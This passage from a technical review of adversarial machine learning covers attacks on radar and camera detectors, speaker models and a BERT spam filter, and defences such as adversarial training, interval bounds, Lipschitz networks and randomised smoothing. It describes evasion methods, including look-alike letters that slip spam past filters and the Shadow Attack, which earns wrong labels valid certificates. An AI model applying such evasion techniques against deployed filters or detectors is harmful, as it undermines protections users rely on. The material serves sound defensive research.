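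The researchers used corner reflectors to disrupt the radar images. A corner reflector is a set of three metal plates at right angles that sends a radar's signal straight back. A reflector one foot wide can have a radar cross-section of 500 square metres, over 50 times that of the aircraft in the Navy handbook's example.

Researchers trained a detector to find vehicles in radar scenes and identify each as one of ten types. They scored it by mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 100% and measures how well the detector both locates and identifies vehicles. The detector scored 57%. When they added a simulated reflector to the centre of each vehicle, the score fell to 32%. Reflectors at random places in the scene made no difference. They then retrained the detector to recognize vehicles with reflectors at their centres, and its score on such vehicles rose to 56%.

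Retraining recovered 24 of the 25 lost points, but the test was easy. The reflections came from a computer model, and the reflectors were of the same kind and in the same place as in training. A real crew could move the reflectors or add more. The researchers tried every position on a few images and found that three reflectors did the most damage when clustered near one vehicle, but they didn't report retraining the detector against that arrangement. They expect that a large enough reflector, or enough small ones, could hide a vehicle completely. Much as heavy chaff defeated Würzlaus, this would defeat a retrained detector, because the image would no longer contain a usable echo from the vehicle.

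Zhang and colleagues doubt that an opponent would rely on reflectors, because bright spots in a radar image attract attention and might prompt someone to send a camera to check. An opponent with digital radio-frequency memory could instead add false echoes anywhere in the scene, which might fool human analysts as well as the model.

### Printed patches and altered voices

In the camera tests, a drone flying at up to 400 feet filmed a Jeep driving through rough country, with and without colourful printed patches attached to the Jeep or laid along its route. The researchers had full knowledge of the three detection models they attacked. When they added patches digitally to images from the models' own data sets, detection rates fell to nearly zero.

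The printed patches were much less reliable. At about 100 feet, they could make a model report the Jeep as two objects. Above that height they stopped working, because the camera could no longer resolve the pattern.

A patch looks smaller as the camera moves away, so its width has to grow in proportion to the distance. If a 3-foot patch worked at 100 feet, the same camera at 25,000 feet would require a patch 750 feet wide. Zhang and colleagues estimate that an opponent might need patches the size of football fields, which would rule out hiding a moving vehicle this way. But the number of pixels the patch covers matters more than the altitude, and surveillance aircraft often carry longer lenses, which would let a smaller patch cover enough pixels to work.

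The researchers also calculate that a patch that worked in 99% of frames would still allow one correct detection every 3.3 seconds in video at 30 frames a second. They assume that errors in different frames are unrelated. But consecutive frames look almost the same, so a patch that fools the model in one frame will probably fool it in the next, and the gaps between detections could be much longer.

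Simple interference did more damage than a computed attack in tests on a model that identifies speakers by voice. The model identified the speaker in 82% of Mandarin recordings. The computed attack reduced this to 70%, added static reduced it to 56%, and a lower sampling rate reduced it to 32%. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the computed attack was designed to fool a model that transcribes speech.

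The proposed remedies for the sampling attack illustrate the two kinds of defence. Builders could retrain the model on recordings at many sampling rates, or convert every recording to the lowest rate before the model processes it. Conversion prevents the attacker from choosing the rate, so it also covers rates that nobody thought to include in the training set.

Combining sensors would also make an attack harder, since a printed patch doesn't affect a radar. But Zhang and colleagues warn against settling disagreements between sensors by majority vote. They cite the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018, when two of its three kinds of sensor failed to detect her correctly.

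### Spare models and the speed of repair

Zhang and colleagues tested two further defences on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. Their simple classifier was 73% accurate. An attacker with an exact copy of it reduced its accuracy to 8%. An attacker who knew neither its design nor its training data still reduced it to 18% by developing the attack on a substitute model.

The first defence keeps spare models. The builders split the training data, train a separate model on each part, and replace the model in service if an opponent steals it. With the data split three ways, each model was only 10 to 12% accurate when attacked using a substitute model. A single model trained on all the data was 18% accurate, so the researchers recommend spares only when theft is likely. Even then, replacing a stolen model raises accuracy under attack only from 8% to between 10 and 12%.

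The second defence shuffles the pixels of every image in an order that the attacker can't easily reproduce. This made attacks much less effective, but it cut the classifier's accuracy on ordinary images by 20%, because this type of network relies on patterns among neighbouring pixels. A spread-spectrum receiver avoids this loss because undoing its code recovers the signal and spreads out the interference. The classifier can't do the same, because putting the pixels of an attacked image back in order would also restore the attack.

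The study's main borrowing from electronic warfare is its emphasis on speed. Zhang and colleagues drew on the radar contest of the Second World War and adapted the observe-orient-decide-act loop, a military model of how each side reacts to the other. They estimated how long each stage might take:

| Stage | Estimated time |
|---|---|
| Notice the attack | Highly variable, depending on luck, spot checks or statistical alerts |
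| Develop a software fix or new tactics | Days to weeks |
| Update the software | Hours |
| Train personnel | Weeks |

They consider protecting a model against one specific attack often trivial once the attack has been detected. Detecting it is the hard part, because an attack that hides a vehicle leaves no alert to investigate. In the exposure model, the time to a fix has to include the time taken to detect the attack, so faster retraining may reduce exposure very little.

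Besides simulating its reflectors, the study left out decoys that cause false alarms and didn't assess how an opponent might break into a network to alter images directly. It tested only a few of the possible models and attacks. Zhang and colleagues present their success rates as illustrations and expect the threat to change as attacks improve.

### Retraining a spam filter

The reflector test couldn't show whether retraining also protects against attacks missing from the stored set. Salman, Islam and colleagues tested this for text messages in *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (2026). They trained the language model BERT to detect spam, then altered spam messages in nine ways. They retrained one version of the filter on the full range of attacks, and another on just two: inserting a letter into a word and inserting invisible characters. The table shows the share of altered spam each version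 caught for four of the attacks left out of the second version's retraining.

| Attack | Before retraining | Retrained on two attacks | Retrained on the full range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space inside a word | 94.1% | 96.4% | 98.7% |
| Deleted letter | 95.2% | 98.5% | 98.7% |
| Hidden codes that reverse the text | 86.5% | 94.2% | 98.2% |
| Look-alike letters from other alphabets | 41.3% | 79.7% | 99.5% |

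Spaces, deletions and inserted letters belong to one family of attacks because they all change ordinary characters. Within that family, the version trained on two attacks came within 2.3 points of the version trained on the full range. The gap was 4.0 points for reversed text and 19.8 points for look-alike letters, such as a Cyrillic "а" in place of a Latin "a". Salman and colleagues conclude that protection carries over well within a family but unevenly between families.

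The filter already caught at least 94% of the messages within the family before any retraining, so the good result there is less impressive than it looks. A fairer measure is the share of the possible improvement achieved by retraining on the two stored attacks. That share was over 90% for deleted letters, about two-thirds for both reversed text and look-alike letters, and about half for spaces. The largest remaining gap was for look-alike letters, mainly because the filter was so weak against them at the start.

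Look-alike letters are also the gap that matters in practice. In altered messages sent between real phones, these letters arrived intact, but the codes for reversing text did not. Look-alike letters also reduced the detection rate of Mezo, the best of three commercial filtering apps, from 89.6% to 41.2%.

Retraining on the full range also raised the share of legitimate messages that the filter marked as spam from 0.30% to 0.82%. If 5% of messages were spam, about one in seven flagged messages would be legitimate, compared with one in 18 before retraining.

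The researchers tested the retrained filter on a fixed set of altered messages, so a spammer who kept adjusting messages until they got through might do much better. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues found in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) that many language-model defences that had looked strong against fixed attacks failed against attacks adapted to them.

### Searching for the worst alteration

Adversarial training in Madry's sense brings an adapting attacker into the training itself. Nobody can calculate the worst alteration exactly for a large network, so the training program approximates it with a multi-step attack called projected gradient descent. It starts with an input $x$, usually after adding a small random change. It then calculates the gradient, which gives the direction in which to change each input value to raise the loss. It moves every value a small step $\alpha$ in that direction,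 and brings back any value that has gone outside the threat set:

$$x^{(k+1)} = \Pi_{T(x)}\!\left(x^{(k)} + \alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\nabla_{x}\,\ell(\theta, x^{(k)}, y)\right).$$

Here $\Pi_{T(x)}$ means moving to the nearest point inside the threat set. After $K$ steps, the program adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the altered input:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \tau\,\nabla_\theta\,\ell(\theta, x^{(K)}, y),$$

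where $\tau$ sets the size of the adjustment. It then moves to the next batch of inputs and attacks the new weights.

*Generalist++* (Wang, Mo and colleagues, 2025) uses a typical setup for CIFAR-10, in which the attack can change each colour value by up to 8/255 of the brightness scale and takes ten steps of 2/255. Each weight update then requires about 11 gradient calculations instead of one, so training takes roughly 11 times as much computing. For ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, the paper cuts the attack to three steps to save computing.

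A single-step attack takes even less computation because it calculates the gradient only once, then moves every value by the full $\varepsilon$. For a weighted-sum classifier, this finds the worst alteration exactly, because the gradient points the same way everywhere. But a network's loss can curve, so a full step may go too far.

Suppose that moving an image a distance $\delta$ in the direction of the gradient changes the loss to

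$$\ell(\delta) = 0.1 + 3\sin\!\left(\frac{\pi\delta}{\varepsilon}\right), \qquad 0 \le \delta \le \varepsilon.$$

The original image has a loss of 0.1, so the model gives the correct label a probability of about 90%. A single-step attack moves the full distance $\varepsilon$, where the loss is again 0.1, so the attack appears to have failed. Halfway there, the loss is 3.1 and the correct label's probability is only 4.5%. An attack that moves a quarter of the distance at a time reaches the halfway point in two steps.

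Single-step training can produce this kind of curve because it rewards weights that give a low loss where the single step lands, regardless of the loss between there and the original input. Researchers call the result catastrophic overfitting. Accuracy against a multi-step attack can fall to nearly zero within one pass through the training data, while accuracy against the single-step attack stays high. Builders who test only with the single-step attack will think the training is working. They can detect the collapse by testing regularly with a multi-step attack and make it less likely by penalizing sharp changes in the gradient.

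Multi-step training has a different problem: the network can keep getting better at resisting attacks on its training images without getting better at resisting them on others. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes a network whose accuracy under attack on new images peaked just after the training program first reduced the size of its weight adjustments, then fell significantly as training continued. Stopping training early avoids much of this decline.

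### The best results so far

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests defended classifiers with AutoAttack, a set of four attacks that includes one that doesn't use gradients. On CIFAR-10, with each colour value allowed to change by up to 8/255, the best model, from 2024, correctly classifies 73.71% of images under attack and 93.68% of unaltered images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports no newer entries in this category as of July 2026.

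The original model by Madry and colleagues classifies 44.04% of attacked images correctly, almost 30 points below the current best result. Much of the improvement came from larger networks and more data. The leading model trained on 300 million synthetic images, compared with the 50,000 photographs in the CIFAR-10 training set. Careful single-step training can come close to the original result with a smaller network than Madry's. Two such methods on the leaderboard reach 43.21% and 43.93%.

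Attacks succeed more often on harder tasks. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes instead of CIFAR-10's ten, the best model on RobustBench correctly classifies 75.22% of unaltered images but only 42.66% of attacked ones.

Bunzel gives a higher top score for CIFAR-10, 75.28%, but further testing lowered it. The score belongs to *MeanSparse* (2024), a method that suppresses small variations in the internal signals of an adversarially trained network. When researchers adapted an attack to this extra processing, accuracy fell to 73.10%, slightly below the 73.71% of the same network without it. An earlier network scored 71.07% without the processing and 72.08% with it, but only 68.94% under the adapted attack. Even a standard set of strong attacks can therefore show an improvement that doesn't exist. RobustBench lists these lower figures alongside the AutoAttack scores.

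Adversarial training also makes models less accurate on ordinary images. Bunzel found that the CIFAR-10 models in this category were on average 7.6 points less accurate than ordinary models of the same or similar design. The leading robust model does better than most, but it still misclassifies 6.3% of unaltered images, compared with 0.5% for the best ordinary classifier.

Higher accuracy under attack doesn't always make a system safer. Many systems pass an input to a person when the model's confidence is low. Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt (2026), in *Robustness Meets Uncertainty*, found that several training methods reduced errors under attack but made the remaining errors harder to distinguish from correct answers. More of those errors could then go unreviewed.

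### New algorithms, larger changes and other kinds of change

Protection from multi-step training carries over fairly well to other attacks that search the same set of allowed perturbations. Wang and colleagues trained a network against a ten-step attack. The network classified 48.29% of images correctly under a 20-step version and 44.37% under AutoAttack, while ordinary networks usually score close to zero. Protection carries over less well with some training variants. For one, accuracy fell from 42.73% under the 20-step attack to 32.70% under AutoAttack.

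The training objective doesn't reward a model for resisting changes larger than $\varepsilon$. Madry and colleagues trained a classifier of handwritten digits to withstand changes of up to 0.3 of the brightness scale. Its accuracy held for changes up to that size and dropped sharply for slightly larger ones. The accuracy of their CIFAR-10 model fell more gradually. Builders can train with a larger $\varepsilon$, but this usually reduces accuracy on ordinary images further.

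Results are mixed for other kinds of alteration, even when the alterations are small. Wang and colleagues also used a threat set that limits the square root of the sum of the squared changes to 128/255. An attacker could spend all of this on one colour value and change it by half the brightness scale, 16 times the limit in the usual threat set. On the other hand, changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 would exceed the new limit about 3.5 times over. Each threat set therefore allows attacks that the other rules out. These are the results for the smaller of their two networks, with AutoAttack:

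| Training | Unaltered images | Limit on each value | Limit on the combined change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on each value only | 84.32% | 44.37% | 56.99% |
| Both limits, with losses averaged | 85.61% | 39.48% | 61.34% |
| Separate learners, with weights merged | 86.94% | 46.24% | 65.09% |

Averaging the losses from both kinds of attack gained 4.4 points on the second limit and lost 4.9 on the first. Wang and colleagues avoided this trade-off by training two copies of the network, one for each threat set, while a third network kept a running average of their weights. Later in training, they periodically reset both copies to that average. The trade-off was also smaller on a larger network, where averaging the losses gained 9 points on the second limit and lost half a point on the first.

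Wang and colleagues summarize protection against both kinds of attack by averaging the two scores, which gives 55.67% for the merged network. This average is too favorable to the defender because an attacker free to use either kind could choose whichever worked on a given image. Accuracy could then be no higher than the lower score, 46.24%.

### How well "patching" fits

Neither of these threat sets contains a large printed patch, so builders who begin to encounter patches have to train for them as well. One approach is continual robust training, in which builders start with a model that resists one kind of alteration and fine-tune it for each new kind as it appears. This takes much less computing than starting again, but each round can weaken the protection gained in earlier ones, much as Wismar's frequency changes interfered with Würzlaus. Builders can reduce this loss by including some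 earlier attacks in each round, though this makes training slower.

This is still patching, even if every round uses a full multi-step search, because each threat set is added only after someone sees or thinks of a new kind of attack. Retraining on stored examples is patching in a stricter sense, although the spam filter shows that a patch can partly protect against attacks it wasn't made for.

"Patch" is a misleading word for a single round of multi-step adversarial training. The model's builders choose a threat set without waiting for a particular attack, and the model keeps most of its protection against attack algorithms not used in training. This is closer to raising a radar's power than to filtering out one jammer's signal. Single-step training has the same objective, but it produces only a patch if it collapses, because the model then resists little beyond one algorithm.

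Multi-step training still falls short of general hardening in radar, because attackers can often ignore the limit $\varepsilon$. It also provides no certificate, so a better search may find alterations that the training missed even within that limit.

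## Certified robustness

A certificate proves that no alteration within the threat set can change the model's output for a given input. A program shows this without running attacks, by calculating how far such alterations could move the model's scores and checking that this is too little to change the label.

### What a certificate proves

A deployed classifier may receive images that have already been altered. Suppose the threat set allows each colour value to change by up to 8/255, and a program certifies the image that arrives. If an attacker made that image by changing an original within this limit, the original is also within the limit of the altered image. The alteration therefore did not change the label the model gives.

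In *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on one family of certified models, Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) stress that a certified prediction can still be wrong, because the certificate proves only that the prediction is stable. An extreme example is a model that labels every image a cat. All its predictions qualify for a certificate, whatever the threat set, but it is right only 10% of the time on a test with ten equally common classes.

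Researchers report certified accuracy, the share of test images that the model labels correctly and a program can certify as robust. The model's true accuracy against the best possible attacker lies between its certified accuracy and its accuracy under an actual attack. Certified accuracy can underestimate the true figure because some robust predictions are hard to prove robust, while accuracy under an actual attack can overestimate it because the attack may miss some weaknesses.

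The running time of exact methods grows exponentially with the size of the network in the worst case. Most certificates come from faster calculations that sometimes fail to certify a robust prediction.

### Interval bounds in a small network

Interval bound propagation is one of the simplest of these calculations. It replaces each number in the network with a range and calculates the range of each layer's outputs from the range of its inputs.

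Consider a network with two inputs, $x_1 = 0.6$ and $x_2 = 0.4$. It calculates their sum and their difference, and replaces any negative result with zero, an operation called ReLU. The margin by which label A beats label B is then

$$m = \max(0,\,x_1+x_2) - \max(0,\,x_1-x_2) - 0.3.$$

For this input the margin is 0.5, so the network chooses A. The table shows the ranges when an attacker may change each input by up to 0.1 or 0.15.

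| Quantity | Original value | Changes up to 0.1 | Changes up to 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 0.6 | 0.5 to 0.7 | 0.45 to 0.75 |
| $x_2$ | 0.4 | 0.3 to 0.5 | 0.25 to 0.55 |
| Sum after ReLU | 1.0 | 0.8 to 1.2 | 0.7 to 1.3 |
| Difference after ReLU | 0.2 | 0 to 0.4 | 0 to 0.5 |
| Margin | 0.5 | 0.1 to 0.9 | −0.1 to 1.0 |

The lowest margin is the lowest sum minus the highest difference. The margin stays positive for changes up to 0.1, so the prediction is certified, but its range extends below zero for changes up to 0.15, so this method can't certify the prediction there.

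In fact, no change of up to 0.15 alters the label, because the true lowest margin is 0.2. The interval calculation underestimates this margin because it combines the lowest sum, which requires $x_1 = 0.45$, with the highest difference, which requires $x_1 = 0.75$.

An exact verifier can fix this by considering two cases. If $x_1$ is at least as large as $x_2$, the margin simplifies to $2x_2 - 0.3$, which is at least 0.2. If $x_1$ is smaller, the ReLU sets the difference to zero and the margin is at least 0.4. The margin is positive in both cases, so the verifier certifies the prediction. But each ReLU that could be either active or inactive doubles the number of cases, and 50 of them give more than a quadrillion. Modern verifiers use bounds to rule out most cases early.

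For a whole layer that multiplies its inputs by a matrix $W$ and adds $b$, suppose the input ranges have midpoints $c$ and half-widths $r$. The output ranges have

$$c' = Wc + b, \qquad r' = |W|\,r,$$

where $|W|$ is the matrix with every minus sign removed. This takes about as much computing as running the network twice, according to *Fast and Stable Interval Bounds Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (2019).

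The ranges become more pessimistic with each layer, so the final ones for an ordinary deep network are often too wide to be useful. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) showed in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* that a network can be trained so that its ranges stay narrow. The training program takes the lowest score in the correct label's range and the highest in every other label's range, then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss computed from these scores. This loss is never lower than the true worst case, which the attack search in adversarial training can only match or underestimate.

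Builders usually introduce the interval loss gradually and start with a small $\varepsilon$. *Fast and Stable Interval Bounds Propagation* warns that the results depend heavily on this schedule, and that finding a good one for each new data set can take many experiments.

### Limiting how fast the scores can change

A second method limits the network's sensitivity everywhere at once. Here the size of an alteration is its distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes, which researchers call the $\ell_2$ norm. A network has Lipschitz constant $L$ if moving its input by a distance $d$ never moves its list of scores by more than $Ld$. The gap between any two scores can then shrink by at most $\sqrt{2}\,Ld$. If the winning label leads by a margin $m$, no alteration smaller than

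$$R = \frac{m}{\sqrt{2}\,L}$$

can change it. With a margin of 0.5 and a constant of 1, the radius $R$ is about 0.35.

Multiplying the constants of a network's layers gives an upper limit on the constant of the whole network. If each of ten layers can double a distance, the product is 1,024, and the same margin guarantees a radius of only about 0.0003. Designers therefore build layers with constants of at most 1, often from matrices that rotate or reflect their inputs without lengthening them.

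Brau and colleagues compare two networks on one CIFAR-10 image. An ordinary network's margin of 10.2 falls to zero within a distance of about 0.07. A network with a Lipschitz constant of 1 has a certified radius of about 0.24.

Once a network's Lipschitz constant is known, a certificate takes no more computation than an ordinary prediction. But the method restricts the network's design. Attention, the main operation in today's language models, has no finite Lipschitz constant in its standard form, and Brau and colleagues know of no attention-based network with certificates as large as those of image networks that don't use attention.

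The certificate also depends on how accurately the program computes $L$. A common method for estimating a layer's constant approaches the true value from below, so stopping early makes the radius too large. According to Brau and colleagues, Tobler and colleagues found errors of this general kind in the reference program for one certified model. In one demonstration, the program certified 98.42% of handwritten-digit test images at a distance of 1.58, although attacks succeeded within that distance.

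The largest models of this type have improved considerably. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) reports one that correctly classifies 92.7% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images. Its certified accuracy is 81.7% at a distance of 36/255 and 55.8% at 108/255. On ImageNet, a model with two billion weights has 41.0% accuracy on unaltered images and 22.4% certified accuracy at a distance of 1.

### Randomised smoothing

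Randomised smoothing can certify almost any classifier without examining its layers. It builds a new classifier, whose answer is the label that the original one most often gives to noisy copies of the image. The procedure that Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) set out in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* works as follows:

1. Make 100 copies of the image, adding independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every value. The label that the classifier gives most often becomes the candidate.
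2. Make 100,000 new noisy copies and count how many receive the candidate label. The second sample is separate because a label chosen for doing well in one sample would tend to look too strong in it.
3. From that count, calculate a lower bound $p_A$ on the candidate's true probability, at a confidence level of 99.9%.
4. If $p_A$ is above one half, return the label and a radius. Otherwise, abstain.

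If every other label has a probability of at most $p_B$, the certified radius is

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. For example, $\Phi^{-1}(0.99)$ is about 2.33, because 99% of a normal distribution lies below 2.33 standard deviations above its mean. If $\sigma$ is 0.5, the candidate has a probability of at least 0.99, and all other labels together have at most 0.01, then $R$ is 1.16.

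The formula follows from how much an alteration can shift the vote. Altering the image by a distance $d$ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by $d/\sigma$ standard deviations. Cohen and colleagues prove that the vote falls fastest when the boundary between the two labels is flat and lies directly across the path of the alteration. Even then, the candidate keeps a probability of

$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \frac{d}{\sigma}\right).$$

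A candidate that starts at 99% therefore drops to 50% only after the image moves 2.33 standard deviations. Without further information about the classifier, nobody can prove a larger radius, because a classifier with that flat boundary would fail just beyond it.

Sampling also limits the radius. Even if all 100,000 copies receive the same label, the samples show with 99.9% confidence only that that label's probability is at least about 0.99993, so the radius can't exceed about $3.8\sigma$. Reaching $4\sigma$ would take about 218,000 copies, and $5\sigma$ about 24 million. At this confidence level, each certificate has up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong, or up to ten errors in 10,000 on average.

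On one 2018 graphics card, certification took 15 seconds for a CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds for an ImageNet image. Predicting an ImageNet label without a certificate took 0.15 seconds with 100 copies, but the classifier abstained on 12% of images. With 10,000 copies, it abstained on 1%. An attacker who can't change the label within the certified radius may still be able to make the vote close enough to force an abstention.

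The choice of $\sigma$ involves a trade-off. More noise can certify larger alterations, but it hides more of the image. These are Cohen and colleagues' results for ImageNet, using the best $\sigma$ they tried for each distance:

| Distance | $\sigma$ | Accuracy on unaltered images | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 67% | 49% |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 57% | 37% |
| 2.0 | 0.50 | 57% | 19% |
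| 3.0 | 1.00 | 44% | 12% |

A distance of 1 allows one value to change across the whole brightness scale, or 1,000 values to change by about 8/255 each. At that distance, the 37% that smoothing reached in 2019 is still well above the 22.4% that Hu and colleagues report for their 2026 model. But their model provides certainty, while smoothing provides 99.9% confidence and takes 100,000 passes through the network instead of one.

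### Certified accuracy beside accuracy under attack

In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) compare certified and adversarial training. They trained two copies of the same seven-layer network, one adversarially and the other with their certified method, AD-CERT, and then attacked both with AutoAttack. TinyImageNet is a smaller version of ImageNet with 200 classes.

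| Data set and limit on each value | Training | Unaltered images | Under AutoAttack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Adversarial | 88.67% | 72.41% | About 0% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | AD-CERT | 79.21% | 68.39% | 65.08% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Adversarial | 73.55% | 41.99% | About 0% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | AD-CERT | 53.69% | 36.69% | 35.84% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Adversarial | 46.78% | 33.16% | About 0% |
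| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | AD-CERT | 40.06% | 31.14% | 28.19% |

The zeros are based on only ten images per network. The verifier spent up to 1,000 seconds on each image without certifying any, so the adversarially trained networks may be much more robust than these figures suggest.

At a limit of 8/255, AD-CERT scores almost 20 points lower than the adversarially trained network on unaltered images but only about 5 points lower under attack. AD-CERT's accuracy against the best possible attacker must lie between 35.84% and 36.69%, while the adversarially trained network has only a known upper bound, 41.99%. A stronger attack could lower that bound substantially, as happened with *MeanSparse*, but it can't take AD-CERT below 35.84% on the same images.

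Certification causes little loss of accuracy on easy tasks. On handwritten digits, with changes of up to 0.3 of the brightness scale, AD-CERT loses 0.6 points on unaltered images and scores 94.64% under attack, slightly above the adversarially trained network's 93.83%.

On CIFAR-10 with a perturbation limit of 8/255, the best certified result that Melis and colleagues list is 40.39%, from SortNet, a network designed to have a Lipschitz constant of 1. The best adversarially trained model on RobustBench scores 73.71% under attack at the same limit. Some of that gap comes from the RobustBench model's larger network and training set, but adversarial training is still the better choice for a builder who wants the highest measured accuracy under attack.

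### Why certified training also uses attacks

Some machine-learning research supports the proposal to pair certificates with general hardening. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) write in *Position* that most defences respond to particular attacks, while certified defences rule out a whole family of attacks. This difference is harder to see in how builders train the models.

Training only on interval bounds tends to constrain a network too much. The calculated worst case may combine conditions that can't occur together, as in the small network above, yet training still adjusts the weights to reduce it. This narrows the intervals but limits what the network can learn from ordinary images. Earlier studies found, however, that tighter bounds give worse results in training, probably because they make the loss harder to minimize.

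Most of the best recent methods therefore mix the interval loss with a loss on attacked inputs:

$$(1-\alpha)\,\ell_{\text{attack}} + \alpha\,\ell_{\text{interval}}.$$

The first loss is usually too low and the second too high, so a mixture can be closer to the true worst-case loss than either. In AD-CERT, the first part of the mixture comes from an adversarially trained "teacher" network. The new network learns to give attacked images the same probabilities that the teacher gives the originals.

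On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, AD-CERT raises certified accuracy from 55.99% with interval training alone to 65.08%, and accuracy on unaltered images from 67.49% to 79.21%. At 8/255, certified accuracy rises only from 35.28% to 35.84%.

Melis and colleagues tried values of $\alpha$ between 0.0005 and 0.05 on TinyImageNet. Reducing $\alpha$ increased accuracy on both unaltered and attacked images. Certified accuracy also increased at first, but it fell sharply when the interval loss had too little weight, so even a very small share of interval training can determine whether a verifier succeeds.

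High accuracy under attack doesn't guarantee high certified accuracy. Under identical conditions at 2/255, a rival method called CC-DIST scored 69.97% under AutoAttack, compared with 68.38% for AD-CERT. But the verifier certified only 59.80% of CC-DIST's predictions as correct and robust, compared with 65.20% of AD-CERT's.

Once training includes this mixture, the training loss is no longer a reliable upper bound on the worst-case loss. The guarantee comes from a separate verifier that checks each prediction after training. So certified and adversarial training can use many of the same attacks, and they differ mainly in whether a verifier can prove afterwards that the trained model is robust.

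### Wrong labels with valid certificates

An attacker can exploit a user who takes a certificate as a sign that an image is genuine. *Breaking certified defenses* (Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein, 2020) does this with a method called the Shadow Attack. Its changes to the image are too large for the certificate's threat set, but they are smooth and avoid strong shifts in colour, so they look like natural light and shadow. The attack also moves the image far enough into the region of a wrong label that the certification program issues a certificate.

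The attack on randomised smoothing looks for one alteration that makes the classifier give the same wrong label to hundreds of noisy copies of an image. On CIFAR-10 with $\sigma$ at 0.5, the altered images had an average certified radius of 0.65, compared with 0.47 for natural images, and their radii were also larger at the three other noise levels. On ImageNet, the averages were nearly equal at the lowest noise level, but the altered images had clearly smaller radii at the two higher levels. A small radius might therefore have aroused suspicion at those levels, although Ghiasi and colleagues tried only ten wrong labels per ImageNet image to save computation.

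They also attacked networks certified with interval bounds. For the larger CIFAR-10 networks, about 50% of the altered images received both a wrong label and a certificate at 2/255, and about 33% did at 8/255. Natural images received both a correct label and a certificate slightly less often, at about 46% and 29% respectively.

All these certificates were valid because no image close to each altered image received a different label, but the unaltered original was too far away for the certificate to cover. Cullen and colleagues argue that a certificate therefore can't distinguish clean images from attacked ones, and that users can reliably act only on its absence. A system could send uncertified images to a person for review, but the Shadow Attack's images would often avoid it.

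Publishing certificates can also help attackers. If attackers know that no change smaller than 0.5 will work, they can start searching at 0.5. *Et Tu Certifications* (2023) tested an attack that uses this information. The attack found small successful changes 74% more often than comparable attacks, and reduced their median size by more than 10%. These changes lie outside the certified radius, so they don't break the guarantee, but Cullen and colleagues recommend showing certificates only to trusted users.

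### Changes that the threat set leaves out

Even a long list of small changes may fall outside a certificate. Smoothing with Gaussian noise certifies a limit on total distance, which translates poorly into a limit on each value. If an attacker changes all $d$ values in an image by $\varepsilon$, the distance is $\varepsilon\sqrt{d}$. The largest change to every value that a radius $R$ is certain to cover is therefore

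$$\varepsilon = \frac{R}{\sqrt{d}}.$$

A radius of 1.16 covers changes of up to about 5.3/255 in each value of a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values. For an ImageNet image with 150,528 values, the limit is less than 0.8/255 per value.

Larger images can sometimes tolerate more noise, which offsets this loss. A 224 by 224 image has 16 pixels for each pixel in a 56 by 56 image. Averaging those 16 reduces the noise to a quarter, so a classifier could use four times the $\sigma$ and certify four times the distance. The limit per value would then stay the same, but only if the classifier didn't need the extra detail that the noise hides. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes versions of smoothing that cover other shapes, as well as several negative results about the method.

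Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023) defend certificates for small changes despite these limits in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* They accept that real attackers don't have to keep their changes small, and that many can't control every pixel. But they consider resistance to small changes a minimum requirement for safety-critical uses and a foundation for resisting other kinds of change. They also argue that certificates can end the cycle of new attacks and defences, at least within the threat set. In theory, a model could be accurate, robust and easy to certify all at once if images from different classes are far enough apart.

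Certificates also exist for larger, visible changes. PatchCleanser, which Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal published in 2022, protects against a square patch with any content, anywhere in the image. It uses a set of masks, at least one of which will completely cover the patch wherever it is. If a clean image keeps its correct label under every pair of masks, no patch of the stated size can defeat the defence. If a patch produces a wrong label, adding the mask that covers the patch restores the correct one, and the program rejects the wrong label because it changed.

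On ImageNet, PatchCleanser classified 83.9% of unaltered images correctly and had 62.1% certified accuracy against patches covering 2% of the image, or about 32 by 32 pixels in a 224 by 224 image. Whether a physical sticker stays within that limit depends partly on distance, because a sticker that covers 2% of the image at 20 metres covers 8% at 10 metres. As a vehicle approaches a sign, the certificate could therefore apply to the first few frames but not to later ones, where the sticker fills more of the image.

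Geometric certificates cover changes such as rotation, which can alter almost every pixel. Nobody can test every possible angle, so *TSS* (Li, Weber and colleagues, 2021) tested many closely spaced angles and used smoothing to certify a radius around each rotated image. If the radius covers the pixel changes between one tested angle and the next, the proof covers every angle in between. *TSS* achieved 30.4% certified accuracy on ImageNet for rotations of up to 30 degrees in either direction. This supports Mangal and colleagues' view that certificates for small changes can be a foundation for other certificates.

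For text, researchers can count edits instead of measuring distance. Brau and colleagues describe a certificate against a limited number of insertions, deletions and substitutions. In a spam filter that reads messages character by character, an added space, a missing letter and a look-alike letter would each count as one edit. Such a certificate could cover all three even if the filter's builders had seen only one, but a spammer could still make more edits than it allows.

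Certificates for separate attacks don't automatically cover those attacks combined. A classifier might have one certificate for a small patch and another for a 10-degree rotation, yet fail when an attacker uses both. Builders would need a new proof for the combination, and it would probably cover fewer images.

### Any algorithm, but a limited set of changes

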